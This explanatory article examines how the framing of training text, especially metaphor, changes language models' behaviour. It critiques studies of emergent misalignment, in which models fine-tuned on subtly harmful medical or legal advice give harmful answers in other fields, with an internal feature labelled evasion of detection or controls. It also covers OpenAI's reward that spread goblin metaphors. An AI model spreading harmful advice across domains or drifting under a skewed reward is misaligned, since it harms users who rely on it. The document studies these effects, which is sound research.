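# How the framing of training text changes a language model's values and behaviour

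## What framing is and how training could pass it on

Framing is the way a text presents its content, including its vocabulary, metaphors, labels, stated purpose and reasons. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn most of what they do from text, and all of that text has some framing. A developer who chooses training text therefore also chooses a framing, whether deliberately or by accident. Researchers have begun to test whether that choice changes how the trained model behaves, especially on subjects the text didn't cover.

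Take one event in two vocabularies.

> The hospital trimmed its costs on Monday. It released forty cleaners and brought in a partner firm to look after the wards.

> The hospital swung the axe on Monday. It threw out forty cleaners and handed the wards to a contractor.

Both versions have the same content: who acted, when, how many people lost their jobs, and who cleans the wards now. The framing is everything else, such as the choice between "trimmed" and "axe", "released" and "threw out", or "partner" and "contractor". If the second version also mentioned that the cleaners had asked for a pay rise the week before, the two would differ in content too, and nobody could tell whether a reader's anger came from the wording or from the added fact.

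The line between framing and content is not perfectly sharp. "Threw out" comes close to a claim that the hospital behaved badly. *The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024), a review of the research on people, argues that every message has to take some form, so no unframed version exists. It also argues that people respond to frames sensibly, because different wordings communicate different information. *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) uses the communication scholar Robert Entman's list of what a frame can emphasise: a problem, a cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. In the hospital example, "trimmed" makes cost the problem, and "swung the axe" makes the hospital the culprit. An experimenter can therefore approach a clean separation of framing from content, but has to argue for it case by case.

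### What training does with wording

A language model is a large function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Training means adjusting the weights, which developers do in stages.

The first and largest stage is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token of general text. This produces a base model, which can continue any document but does not yet act as an assistant. Some developers then add midtraining, which is further training on chosen documents before the model becomes an assistant. These may be synthetic documents, which are articles, stories or reports that another language model wrote as training text. Developers then fine-tune the model on a smaller dataset, usually of example conversations. In reinforcement learning (RL),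 the model produces outputs, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Post-training covers everything that turns a base model into an assistant, including fine-tuning and RL.

Pre-training, midtraining and ordinary fine-tuning all push down the same quantity, the loss:

loss = Σ −log p(token | preceding tokens)

For each token in the text, the model had assigned some probability to the token that actually came next. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, added up over the text. (In fine-tuning on conversations, developers often count only the tokens of the assistant's replies.)

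Suppose each word is one token, and that after "It" in the first hospital report the model gives the next word, "released", a probability of 0.02. With natural logarithms, that word adds about 3.9 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.4, the word adds about 0.9, a reduction of 3.0. The reduction is the same for "forty", which is a fact, if its probability also rises from 0.02 to 0.4. The formula does not distinguish between tokens that carry information and tokens that carry style, so a model that could predict every fact about the hospital but not the report's tone would still have a high loss.

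The cheapest way to guess the tone is often to guess who is writing. One can write the prediction as a mixture over kinds of author:

p(next token | text so far) = Σ p(kind of author | text so far) × p(next token | kind of author, text so far)

Suppose a text's author is equally likely to be a hospital press officer or the editor of a union newsletter. The press officer would write "released" at that point 30% of the time and the editor 1%, so once the word appears, the odds are 30 to 1 in favour of the press officer. If the press officer later uses "partner" with 20% probability and the editor with 1%, a model that updates on "released" gives "partner" a probability of about 19%. A model that still treats the two authors as equally likely gives it about 11% and has a higher loss. The same reasoning applies to characters in fiction, because a villain's first line is good evidence about what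 he will say next.

This shows that guessing the author lowers the loss. It doesn't show that any particular network guesses the author internally, and the numbers are invented, but it suggests how framing could spread. Suppose somebody fine-tunes a model on ten thousand reports in the press officer's vocabulary. The weight changes could just make "released" more likely in reports about dismissals. Or they could make the model write more like a press officer in general, with a press officer's views on strikes and regulators. Both changes lower the loss on the ten thousand reports. The formula alone doesn't determine which of them training will produce, or in what mixture.

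In RL, by contrast, a turn of phrase becomes more common if the outputs that contain it score well, regardless of what the scoring was meant to reward.

### A frame in a prompt

Framing can also reach a model through the prompt, the text that a user types. A prompt changes the preceding tokens in the formula but not the weights, so its framing affects only that conversation unless the product carries text over to later ones. Framing in training text changes the weights, so it could affect every later conversation, including those in which nobody uses the frame's vocabulary.

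The framing of a prompt has a fairly large effect on a model's answers. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, seven open-weight and three closed, politically contentious questions on ten topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They wrote two versions of each question that differed only in the contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The models answered both versions on a five-point scale and in free text, and three of the ten then scored the free-text answers for political stance.

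Every model moved towards the side whose vocabulary the question used, and the average gap between the two wordings was 0.74 points on the five-point scale. Changing the terms reversed which side the answer supported in 16.9% of pairs for the open-weight models and 4.2% for the closed ones. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-6 Luna reversed in 20.9% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite never exceeded 0.9%. The effect was largest for Gaza and gun control and smallest for immigration, at 0.28 points, even though immigration has the most familiar pair of rival terms. The open-text reversal rate for the open-weight models ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which of the three judges scored the answers, so the direction of the shift is more reliable than the exact figure of 16.9%.

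In the experiment's second treatment, the questions carried opposed assumptions, for instance that immigration strains public services or that it helps the economy. The open-weight models moved further here, by 1.22 points on average against 0.88 for terminology. But a new assumption is new content, and the researchers acknowledge that this treatment does not isolate a minimal change of meaning. They also note that contested terms are not strict synonyms, and that what a term presupposes is part of the signal they meant to test.

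Macmillan-Scott and colleagues did not train any models, so their study is indirect evidence about training. Their results fit the idea that models learned from text which words go with which politics, but they also fit a habit of agreeing with the user, which training on human preferences can strengthen. The researchers say they do not identify a training cause, and suggest that finding one would require comparing successive checkpoints of one model, or a base model with its assistant version.

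### Beasts and viruses

Psychologists first tested the effect of framing on people. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in a fictional city, Addison. Half read that crime was "a wild beast preying on" the city and "lurking in" every neighbourhood. The other half read that it was "a virus infecting" the city and "plaguing" the neighbourhoods. The statistics, which made up most of the report, were identical in both versions. The students then said in their own words what Addison should do. Two coders, who did not know which version each student had read, sorted the answers into enforcement (police, prisons, harsher penalties) and reform (schools, jobs, root causes).

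Among readers of the beast version, 74% of proposals favoured enforcement, compared with 56% among readers of the virus version. Only 3% of the students identified the metaphor as the part of the report that had influenced them. In an online repeat, with 253 people in the analysis, the two reports differed only by the word "beast" or "virus" in the first sentence, and the figures were 71% and 54%. When readers instead met the word beforehand, in a separate task that asked for a synonym, and then read a report without it, the gap disappeared (64% and 65%). So the word affected readers' proposals only when it described crime.

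The finding became well known, but a 2014 follow-up did not reproduce it. In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), the same two psychologists had replaced open answers with a list of five policies and reported the effect again. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) followed up that list version in four experiments, one in Dutch and three in English. It added a plain condition ("Crime is a problem") and a version of the report without the other metaphors in the original text, such as the city's weakened "defense systems". None of the four experiments found an effect of the frame. In those that asked for preferences both before and after reading, people moved towards enforcement whichever word they had seen. The first three experiments had about 250 people each, too few to detect a small effect by the researchers'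 own calculation, but the fourth had 1,026.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that people had come to see one of the five policies differently. In 2011 people rated neighbourhood watch programmes as slightly closer to enforcement than to reform (59 on a scale from 0 to 100), but in 2014 they rated them as closer to reform (37). Thibodeau and Boroditsky recoded that option and pooled the comparable part of the fourth experiment with their own new data. They found the effect again, but it was much smaller: 34.0% of people who read the "beast" version chose enforcement, compared with 29.6% of those who read the "virus" version. They also objected that "problem" is not a neutral control, because it differs from "beast" in vividness and many other ways.

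They had a reason for the recoding, but they did it after the disappointing result. Under the old coding, the pooled data showed the opposite of the predicted effect, with virus readers appearing to favour enforcement more than beast readers did. An effect is not robust if its direction depends on how one ambiguous option is coded. Their better evidence is a further experiment that dropped the option and offered only street patrols or education reform. In it, 61.0% of beast readers and 53.4% of virus readers chose patrols, a gap of under 8 points, compared with 18 in the first study. In 2011 they had written that the metaphor made more difference than party did, but in this experiment the gap between Republicans and Democrats was 22 points.

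Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, returned to the open question with 115 German speakers and also got mixed results. They found the effect with a one-tailed test, but not when they counted mixed answers as the original study had. The wider literature gives metaphor more support. Brugman, Burgers and Vis pooled 91 effects on political opinion from a total sample of 34,783 and found that metaphorical frames shifted beliefs and attitudes compared with non-metaphorical ones. The effect was larger when the metaphor shaped the logic of the whole message than when it lay in individual words. A single word therefore probably has some effect on people, but a smaller one than the 2011 figures suggest, and detecting it would take a large sample.

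In one respect, these experiments resemble prompting more than training, because the participants read one paragraph and answered at once. They weren't raised on ten thousand reports that describe crime as a beast and then asked about something else. A language model can be trained and tested in nearly that way.

### From narrow text to broad behaviour

In *Metaphors are a Source of Cross-Domain Misalignment of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Shu and colleagues (2026) start from the beast and virus metaphors and ask whether the many metaphors in training data influence models in a similar way. They look for this influence in emergent misalignment, which is broad misaligned behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code. An answer counts as misaligned if an evaluation judges it harmful or contrary to the intended values, and each study sets its own criterion.

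If fine-tuning on code can change what a model says in conversations unrelated to code, then training on one subject can affect a model's behaviour on others. Framing might partly determine how widely those effects spread.

The basic experiment trains two copies of one model, with the same settings and number of examples, on datasets that report the same things and differ only in framing. Both copies then take the same out-of-distribution test, which covers situations unlike those in the training data. With the hospital reports, one copy would be trained on thousands of dismissals described in the press officer's words, and the other on the same dismissals in the union editor's. Asking each copy for another report on dismissals would reveal little, because a copy that had only memorised the vocabulary could write the same report as one whose outlook had changed. A better test would ask both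 how a tenant should respond to a rent increase, or whether a town should let a factory discharge into its river. If their answers differ reliably, and neither an unnoticed difference in content nor a quirk of the grading explains it, the framing has changed more than the model's choice of words.

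## Poetry and masked metaphors: a direct test of metaphor in training data

A metaphor describes one kind of thing as if it were another. For example, "the foundation of a theory" treats a theory as a building. Hu and colleagues suspected that metaphors help a model's bad behaviour spread from one subject to another because they connect the two. Their example is "bypass", which literally means to go round a physical obstacle. They think a model that learns the word as a metaphor in harmful medical advice might apply the same idea to computer security.

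The experiments varied metaphor in four ways: adding poems to a model's training data, masking metaphors in harmful training text, masking them in corrective training text, and swapping them in prompts. The first three change the content of the training data as well as its framing, because adding poems introduces new text and masking metaphors removes words.

### The models, the advice and the scoring

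The main model was Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights. The second was DeepSeek-R1-8B, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion weights. Both are reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Hu and colleagues turned this reasoning off during fine-tuning and back on for the tests.

The harmful data came from an earlier study of emergent misalignment. It pairs questions about medicine, law and security with bad advice that looks innocent. In one example, a user asks how to store passwords safely on a shared library computer. The bad answer recommends a reputable password manager, then tells the user to tick "Remember this device" and "Keep me logged in". A good answer advises against storing passwords there at all.

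After training on bad advice in one field, a model answered questions from the other fields and from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods. The original Qwen3-32B, without any harmful fine-tuning, graded the harm in each answer as Insignificant, Minor, Moderate, Major or Critical. The grading prompt included worked examples, with the bad password answer rated Critical and the good one Insignificant. Answers rated Major or Critical counted as misaligned.

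Hu and colleagues refer to answers throughout, but in their published grading prompt they ask how misaligned the model's "thinking process" is. So the percentages probably describe the model's written reasoning more than its final advice.

### Poems before bad advice

For the first experiment, Hu and colleagues continued pre-training both models on 42,700 poems. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on the harmful medical advice for ten epochs (passes through the data) and DeepSeek-R1-8B on the harmful legal advice for two. For comparison, they fine-tuned a second copy of each model on the same advice without first training it on the poems. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

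| Model and harmful data | Test questions | No poems | Poems first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, medical | Security | 24.5% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, medical | Legal | 23.8% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, medical | TruthfulQA | 13.5% | 45.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, legal | Security | 7.0% | 16.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, legal | Medical | 24.4% | 33.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, legal | TruthfulQA | 34.5% | 49.5% |

These differences are large, especially for Qwen3-32B, whose Critical answers on security questions rose from 14.5% to 43.8%. Hu and colleagues infer that metaphor-rich data affects larger models more. But the two models also differed in family, the field of the bad advice and the number of training epochs, so size is only one possible explanation.

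Contrary to the paper's claim, the design doesn't isolate the effect of metaphor-rich text, because the models trained without poems were given no other text in their place. Qwen3-32B had already been post-trained to behave as a careful assistant. Further training on any large body of text could weaken that behaviour and make the model easier to corrupt. Training on an equal amount of plain prose, such as encyclopaedia articles, would show how much of the 29-point rise on security questions comes from poetry in particular, but the main comparison has no such run.

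In an experiment reported in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), researchers took checkpoints from different points in pre-training and fine-tuned each on the same insecure code. Some became measurably more misaligned and others slightly safer. Further pre-training might therefore change how a model reacts to harmful fine-tuning, in either direction, even if the added text has no special property. This makes one comparison per model weak evidence for a claim about poems. The three test sets agree, but for each model they test the same pair of trained copies.

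As a step towards separating the effect of metaphor from that of the rest of a poem, Hu and colleagues repeated the DeepSeek-R1-8B experiment after replacing the metaphors they had detected with blank mask tokens. On security questions, 7.0% of answers were misaligned without poems, 12.9% with masked poems and 16.4% with full poems. The full poems therefore added 9.4 percentage points, of which 5.9 remained when the detected metaphors were masked. On medical questions, the full poems also added 9.4 points, of which 4.1 remained.

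If the results are taken at face value, the metaphors account for 37% of the increase on security questions and 56% on medical ones. The rest must have other causes, such as the poems' unusual syntax, their emotional subjects or the extra training itself. Hu and colleagues also write that metaphors explain only part of the increase.

Even the partial claim is shaky. They tested about 300 questions per field, and a rough calculation, which is not in their paper, gives the standard error of the 3.5-point difference between masked and full poems on security questions:

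√(0.129 × 0.871 / 300 + 0.164 × 0.836 / 300) ≈ 0.029

That is 2.9 points, nearly as large as the difference. The 5.3-point difference on medical questions is about 1.4 standard errors. Either difference could come from chance in which questions they drew, even without counting random variation in training. The ablation also lacks a version of the poems with random words masked, so some of the drop may reflect damage to the text in general. However, the metaphor detector misses many metaphors, and those left in the poems may have caused some of the remaining increase.

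### How the detector finds a metaphor

The detector was again Qwen3-32B, prompted with a definition of metaphor and 36 examples. The definition follows a procedure linguists use to annotate metaphors by hand. For each word or phrase, the annotator compares its meaning in the sentence with its basic meaning, which is usually more concrete, more bodily or older. The phrase is metaphorical if the two meanings contrast but the first can be understood by comparison with the second. In "He attacked my argument", "attacked" means criticised, while its basic meaning is physical assault.

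This rule covers far more than comparisons to beasts and viruses. The prompt's examples include "overwhelming" in a sentence about managing diabetes and "valuable" in "valuable work", which most readers wouldn't notice as metaphors. The masking experiments therefore test a very broad class of words and provide little evidence about vivid comparisons in particular.

Hu and colleagues tested the detector on VUA20, a benchmark of text with hand-labelled metaphors. Of the words it marked, 49% were metaphorical according to the human labels (its precision), and it found 45% of the labelled metaphors (its recall). The four other language models they compared had precision between 26% and 29%. They reasonably argue that the low recall makes their test conservative, since the missed metaphors stay in the text and shrink any difference. They also say that precision matters because masking words that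 aren't metaphors introduces other possible causes of any difference, so 49% is poor, even if it is better than the alternatives.

In the harmful medical answers, the detector marked 49,772 words as metaphors. If its VUA20 scores held for that text, about 24,400 of the marks would be correct, about 25,400 would fall on other words, and about 29,800 metaphors would remain unmasked. The real numbers could be better or worse, since Hu and colleagues give no scores for medical advice or for poems. They also had no dependable tool to use instead. *Metaphor identification using large language models* (2025) states that no reliable method yet automates the task, and that the promising results with language models mostly concern single words in isolated sentences.

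### Masking the metaphors in harmful advice

In the second experiment, Hu and colleagues applied this detector to about 19,000 harmful medical answers. They masked every detected metaphor in one copy of the data and the same number of randomly chosen tokens in another. They then fine-tuned a separate Qwen3-32B model on each copy for 20 epochs and asked each model 400 security questions and 400 legal questions.

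On security questions, 28.8% of answers were misaligned after metaphor masking and 47.1% after random masking. On legal questions, the figures were 19.3% and 28.0%. The gaps were much smaller for the two 8B models, DeepSeek-R1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

This is a better experiment than the one with poems, because both copies of the data have gaps and both models go through the same amount of training. With 400 questions per field, the choice of questions can't explain the difference on security, which is more than five standard errors by the same calculation as before. The difference on legal questions is about three. The experiment doesn't rule out chance in the training itself, because two runs on identical data can end differently if they start from different random seeds, and Hu and colleagues report no repeated seeds and no error bars.

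A larger problem is what the masks remove. Take an invented piece of bad advice, first with its metaphor masked and then with a random word masked:

> If your chest hurts during a run, ____ it.

> If your chest hurts ____ a run, push through it.

The harmful recommendation is gone from the first version but remains in the second, where a reader can easily fill in the gap. Metaphors are often verbs and adjectives, which carry much of a sentence's meaning, whereas many random masks cover words such as "the", "of" or "during". A model trained on metaphor-masked text may therefore become less misaligned simply because the text contains less bad advice.

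It's also unclear whether the two copies lost the same amount of text. Hu and colleagues say in one place that the control masked the same number of tokens, and in another that it masked as many tokens as there were metaphors. A detected metaphor can be a phrase, such as "attacked my argument", so if they masked one random token per metaphor, the metaphor-masked copy lost more text.

They considered rewriting the metaphors in literal language but chose masking instead, arguing that it is a minimal change and allows a matched random control. A paraphrase could alter the text's meaning, tone or flow, and many metaphors have no single literal equivalent. These difficulties are real, but a gap alters meaning more than a careful paraphrase does. Replacing "push through it" with "keep running despite it" would preserve the bad advice and remove most of the metaphor, which is much closer to changing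 only the framing.

*Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) used this method for a different purpose, having two language models rewrite metaphorical sentences literally while keeping the meaning the same. Some paraphrases would no doubt be bad, so someone would have to check them. A sensible design would include both paraphrases, to preserve the content, and masks, as a second test with different weaknesses. The masks could also be matched better by pairing each masked metaphor with a literal word of the same part of speech and similar predictability.

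### Less metaphor or less learning?

If metaphor masks remove more meaning, the model has less to learn from the data and should give bad advice less often in every field, including medicine. If metaphors specifically cause behaviour to spread between fields, masking them should leave the bad medical advice mostly intact and reduce only its spread to other fields. Measuring how often both models give bad *medical* advice after training would help distinguish these explanations, but Hu and colleagues don't report those rates for the masked runs.

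In their own tests, Qwen3-32B fine-tuned on medical advice gave misaligned answers to security questions 2.27% of the time after one epoch, 11.4% after five, 24.5% after ten and 47.1% after twenty. Cross-domain misalignment evidently depends heavily on the amount of training. On a straight line between the last two points, the metaphor-masked model's 28.8% corresponds to about twelve epochs of ordinary training. Anything that slowed learning enough for twenty epochs to have the effect of twelve would therefore produce the reported result. The poems could have had the opposite effect, by making the bad advice faster to learn.

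The last figure in that series, 47.1%, is identical to the result for random masking, and Hu and colleagues don't say why. It may be a coincidence, in which case masking tens of thousands of random tokens had no effect on the spread of misalignment. That would suggest the random masks mostly removed unimportant words. Alternatively, the random-mask run may have supplied the last point in the series, which would mean the experiment has no unmasked run of twenty epochs.

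A later paper, *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), offers a way to settle the matter. It compares how strongly fine-tuned models show a trained persona inside the training domain and outside it. For a given pair of domains, the two rates fall close to a straight line after a standard transformation of the percentages (the probit). The slope is about the same across model families, sizes, common training settings and forms of regularisation, as long as training updates the whole model. The relationship can fail when training updates only the last three layers, which could preserve the trained behaviour in its own domain without the unsafe transfer.

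To apply this test to metaphors, researchers could train many models on metaphor-masked and randomly masked advice, for different numbers of epochs, and plot how much bad security advice each model gives against how much bad medical advice it gives. If all the models fell on one line, the masks would have changed only how much the models learned. If the models trained on metaphor-masked advice fell clearly below the line for the others, that would strongly support the claim about cross-domain transfer.

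### One model in three jobs

The main experiments tested Qwen3-32B and also used it to detect metaphors and grade reasoning. It might be lenient towards reasoning that resembles its own, or it might grade reasoning differently depending on which kind of masked text the model was trained on. Hu and colleagues checked this by labelling 200 pieces of reasoning by hand, 100 from each masking condition, on the same five-level scale. The grader came within one level of the human label in 94% of cases after random masking and 90% after metaphor masking.

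It also raised more false alarms after metaphor masking. Among pieces that humans labelled below Major, it scored 11.1% as Major or Critical, compared with 2.9% after random masking. Hu and colleagues point out that these false alarms make the metaphor-masked model look worse than it is, so they can't have produced the result.

Their full counts support them more strongly than that. The human labellers rated 66 of the 100 pieces from the random-mask model Major or Critical, compared with 37 from the metaphor-mask model, a gap of 29 points. The grader's totals for the same pieces were 54 and 42, a gap of 12. The description of the check doesn't mention blinding, so the labellers may have known which model wrote each piece, and that could have influenced them. Still, the grader does not seem to be the weak point of the study.

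The detector's double role is harder to dismiss. Qwen3-32B chose which words to mask, and a fine-tuned copy of it then showed the effect of masking them. It may have chosen words that influence Qwen3-32B for some reason other than metaphor. Masking words chosen by a different detector or by human annotators would test this. The smaller gap for DeepSeek-R1-8B is consistent with this explanation, but model size or shorter training could also account for it. Qwen3-8B's small gap makes one of those two explanations more likely.

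### Corrective text and altered prompts

If metaphors help bad behaviour spread from one field to another, they might also help good behaviour spread. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned Qwen3-32B on 10, 50 or 100 examples of sound medical advice, again masking either metaphors or random tokens. With 10 examples, the share of Critical answers was 47% higher after metaphor masking than after random masking, so the metaphors had been helping to correct the model. With 100 examples, the shares were almost the same, at 10% and 9%.

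This fits both their theory and the simpler explanation equally well. Removing the important words from ten good examples should weaken a good lesson, just as removing them from 19,000 bad examples weakens a bad one. With only ten examples, the choice of examples could also matter more than the masks.

The fourth experiment involved no training. Hu and colleagues put sound medical advice into a misaligned model's prompt and changed one metaphor in the advice. When they changed "fitness is a journey, not a two-week sprint" to "a voyage across the Pacific, not a two-week harbor cruise", which they regard as a shift from safety to danger, Critical answers rose from 20% to 40%. When they changed the body's "warning system" to its "dashboard check engine light", which they regard as more concrete, Critical answers fell from 40% to 20%.

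These swaps keep the advice nearly constant, so they come closer to varying framing alone than the masks do. But they are two hand-picked examples, and a Pacific voyage differs from a journey in length and grandeur as well as danger. Hu and colleagues don't report how many questions the rates are based on, and 20% and 40% could come from as few as five. They also report that a misaligned model gave fewer Critical answers with its written reasoning switched on (13.3%, down from 36.7%). They suggest that metaphors in the reasoning are the likely cause, but don't test this.

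### Changes inside the model

Hu and colleagues also looked for traces of metaphor in Qwen3-32B's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can label a feature by reading the text that activates it most.

They compared activations on security questions before and after the harmful medical fine-tuning, and picked out seven features related to misaligned behaviour. They call three of the features global because these accompany misalignment both inside and outside medicine. The global features are labelled evasion of detection or controls, everyday safety advice, and high-stakes matters. Another three are local to medical misalignment, such as one for aggressive health regimens. The seventh responds to notes and answer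 markers in structured text.

After metaphor masking, the global features rose less than after random masking, while the local features rose more or fluctuated slightly. This is the best evidence in the paper against the idea that metaphor masks only weaken learning, because a model that had learned less should show a smaller rise in the local features too. The evidence is indirect, however, because the activations come from security questions and don't measure how often the model gives bad medical advice.

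The smaller rise in global features is weaker evidence than it seems. Hu and colleagues selected those features because they are associated with misalignment across fields, so a model that shows less misalignment across fields will show less of them, whatever the cause. Hu and colleagues raise a similar objection to an earlier team's work, which had traced emergent misalignment to "persona" features, writing that such a change is "a result not a cause". Also, none of their own seven labels concerns metaphor.

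In one intervention, raising the evasion feature made the original model's answers more misaligned, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. Manipulating the feature did not much improve a model that had already been trained on the bad advice, so the feature can't be the whole mechanism.

Hu and colleagues used the same activations to train a logistic regression to predict whether the next answer would be misaligned. They trained it on 100 questions and tested it on another 100, half of which led to misaligned answers. It was right 75% of the time with ten features and 80% with fifty, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictor may be useful for monitoring, but it doesn't use any information about metaphor and isn't evidence about whether metaphors cause misalignment.

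Models seem to represent metaphor itself. *The Geometry of Metaphor* (2026) reports that a direction in the activations of several models separates metaphorical from literal English sentences, and that intervening along it changed what the models wrote. The study used very simple sentences and did not train models on metaphors or measure the models' values. Finding a similar direction in Qwen3-32B would at least give a more direct way to connect metaphors to the seven features.

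### A clue to the speaker

Nobody seems to have published a replication or independent critique of these experiments. The most similar later training experiment is in *Story Imprinting* (2026), and its design avoids several of the problems above. One language model wrote dialogues in which a character helps another with a spreadsheet or comforts them through a hard time. A second model then added narration, so the researchers could change the narration while keeping the dialogue fixed. In one set of 4,000 stories, the narration used body language and metaphor to suggest that the helper disliked spreadsheets. For example, one helper's fingers stop "as though the mention of ranges had turned the air viscous". In another set the helper liked spreadsheets and disliked giving comfort, and in a third the narration was neutral. The helper never voiced a preference and always gave good advice, and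 the researchers removed any story in which either of two LLM judges found an explicitly stated preference.

They fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6, an open model, on each set with four random seeds. When they offered each model a choice between two tasks, the one trained on stories about reluctant helpers was less likely to choose the spreadsheet. So narration alone can change a model's stated preferences, even in a format unlike the stories. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of metaphor and body language, and a described gesture is arguably content rather than framing. But it keeps the characters' dialogue intact, which masking can't do.

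It also suggests another way metaphors might work. In these stories the metaphor is evidence about a character, and the model takes on the character's attitude. The metaphors in harmful medical advice could work the same way. "Push through it" suggests a breezy, overconfident adviser, who would be careless about passwords and contracts too. Masking the phrase would remove that clue, so misalignment would spread less even if no metaphor linked medicine to security. The masking results of Hu and colleagues can't distinguish this explanation from their own.

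### Analogies

An analogy makes the comparison explicit and draws a conclusion from it. For example, if a company's duty to its customers is like a doctor's duty to patients, then perhaps the company should also disclose risks. Analogies in training text might spread values more effectively than passing metaphors do, but no published training experiment appears to have varied analogies and then measured a model's values. Research on whether models can recognise and produce analogies is much more common, but it too offers little evidence from training. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, describes fine-tuning experiments on analogies between whole texts as "minimal and not particularly informative", and attributes this to the small size of the datasets.

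*GIFARC* (2025) prompted GPT-4.1-mini with fifteen example descriptions of visual puzzles that used analogies, or with the same descriptions rewritten to replace the analogical terms with plainer synonyms. Given the analogies and a worked solution, the model described a new puzzle in terms such as "tidying up", whereas with neither it mostly used terms such as "left" and "symmetrical". The study tested prompting on puzzles, not training on values, but a training experiment on values would need matched text like these rewritten descriptions.

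There is also theory on when training lets a property pass from one thing to another by analogy. Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, define the task with three training facts and one test. Two entities a₁ and a₂ share a property b, and a₂ also has a property c. The model then has to conclude that a₁ has c, which it never saw in training. In their example, a pika and a finch both have feathers, the pika is a bird, and so the finch is a bird. (A real pika is a small mammal, but they measure whether the property transfers, not whether it's true.)

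They prove that, in a simplified one-block transformer, joint training on all three facts makes the internal representations of a₁ and a₂ point in nearly the same direction, so whatever the later part of the network learns about a₂ also applies to a₁. When the facts come in sequence, a model that first learns that the two entities are alike will transfer a new property of one to the other. If it learns the property first, it can fit all the training facts and still fail to transfer it. Their experiments with models of up to 8 billion weights agreed qualitatively with the theory.

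All of this concerns facts about entities, and harmful advice is much messier to transfer. But the poetry experiment used the favourable order, with the poems before the bad advice. If poems teach a model that distant subjects resemble each other, and the bad behaviour then spreads because of that resemblance, poems that come after the advice should have much less effect. They might also have less effect because later training overwrites the advice, so an experiment with the order reversed would too need a second model, trained on plain prose instead of poems.

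## Goblin metaphors in OpenAI's models

In late 2025 and early 2026, several of OpenAI's models developed an unintended habit of using goblins and gremlins as metaphors. Futurism's *OpenAI Strangely Concerned About Goblins* collected examples from users. One noticed a model describing software bugs as "goblins" and "gremlins", and another got the phrase "goblin with a flashlight" in a message about a bug fix. This is a change of framing, because a model that calls a bug a goblin is still reporting the same bug.

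OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) traced the models' habit of using goblin metaphors to a reward for a playful style. Unlike the experiments with poems and masked metaphors, this case comes from commercial products. OpenAI reconstructed the cause afterwards from its own data, which outsiders can't check, and had no second copy of the model for comparison.

### Finding the source

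After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI looked into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the investigation. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI says the increases didn't look especially alarming at the time.

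A rise of 175% makes a word 2.75 times as common, which could mean going from 4 answers in 100,000 to 11. Some of those answers may also have had good reason to mention a goblin. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression that is only weakly tied to what the conversation needs. It recommends reporting the share of responses that contain the expression, the share in which a reader judges it unnecessary or inappropriate, and the length of responses, since a longer answer has more room for any word. OpenAI's percentages don't separate unnecessary uses from relevant ones or account for length, so longer answers or more talk of fantasy games could explain part of the rise.

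Neither would easily explain what OpenAI found after it released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, when the words became more common again. Most of the goblins appeared in replies to users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Choosing it added a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The prompt described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" who must "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The passages OpenAI published don't mention creatures.

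Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as frequent with Nerdy as without it:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

OpenAI argues that a general internet trend would have spread the goblin metaphors more evenly. That's reasonable, but their uneven distribution alone doesn't show that training caused them. Any model asked for playful language will tend to use whimsical metaphors, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may talk about goblins more than others do.

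The better evidence is an audit of the rewards. OpenAI used Codex, its coding tool, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

Training with such a reward would have made the words more common, whether or not it favoured the words themselves. The outputs with goblins may have been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured that playfulness instead. Scoring the same output with "goblin" and with "bug" would separate these possibilities, but OpenAI doesn't report such a test. The 76.2% is a share of datasets, so it doesn't show how much the scores differed.

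### How a small preference grows

A reward that favours a word too slightly to notice in any single answer can still make that word common over a whole training run. As an invented example, suppose each update multiplies the odds of using "goblin" in an answer by 1.01. After 500 updates the odds have grown by a factor of 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145, so odds of 1 to 10,000 become about 1 to 69. Real training is less regular than this, and developers often add penalties that keep a model close to its starting point.

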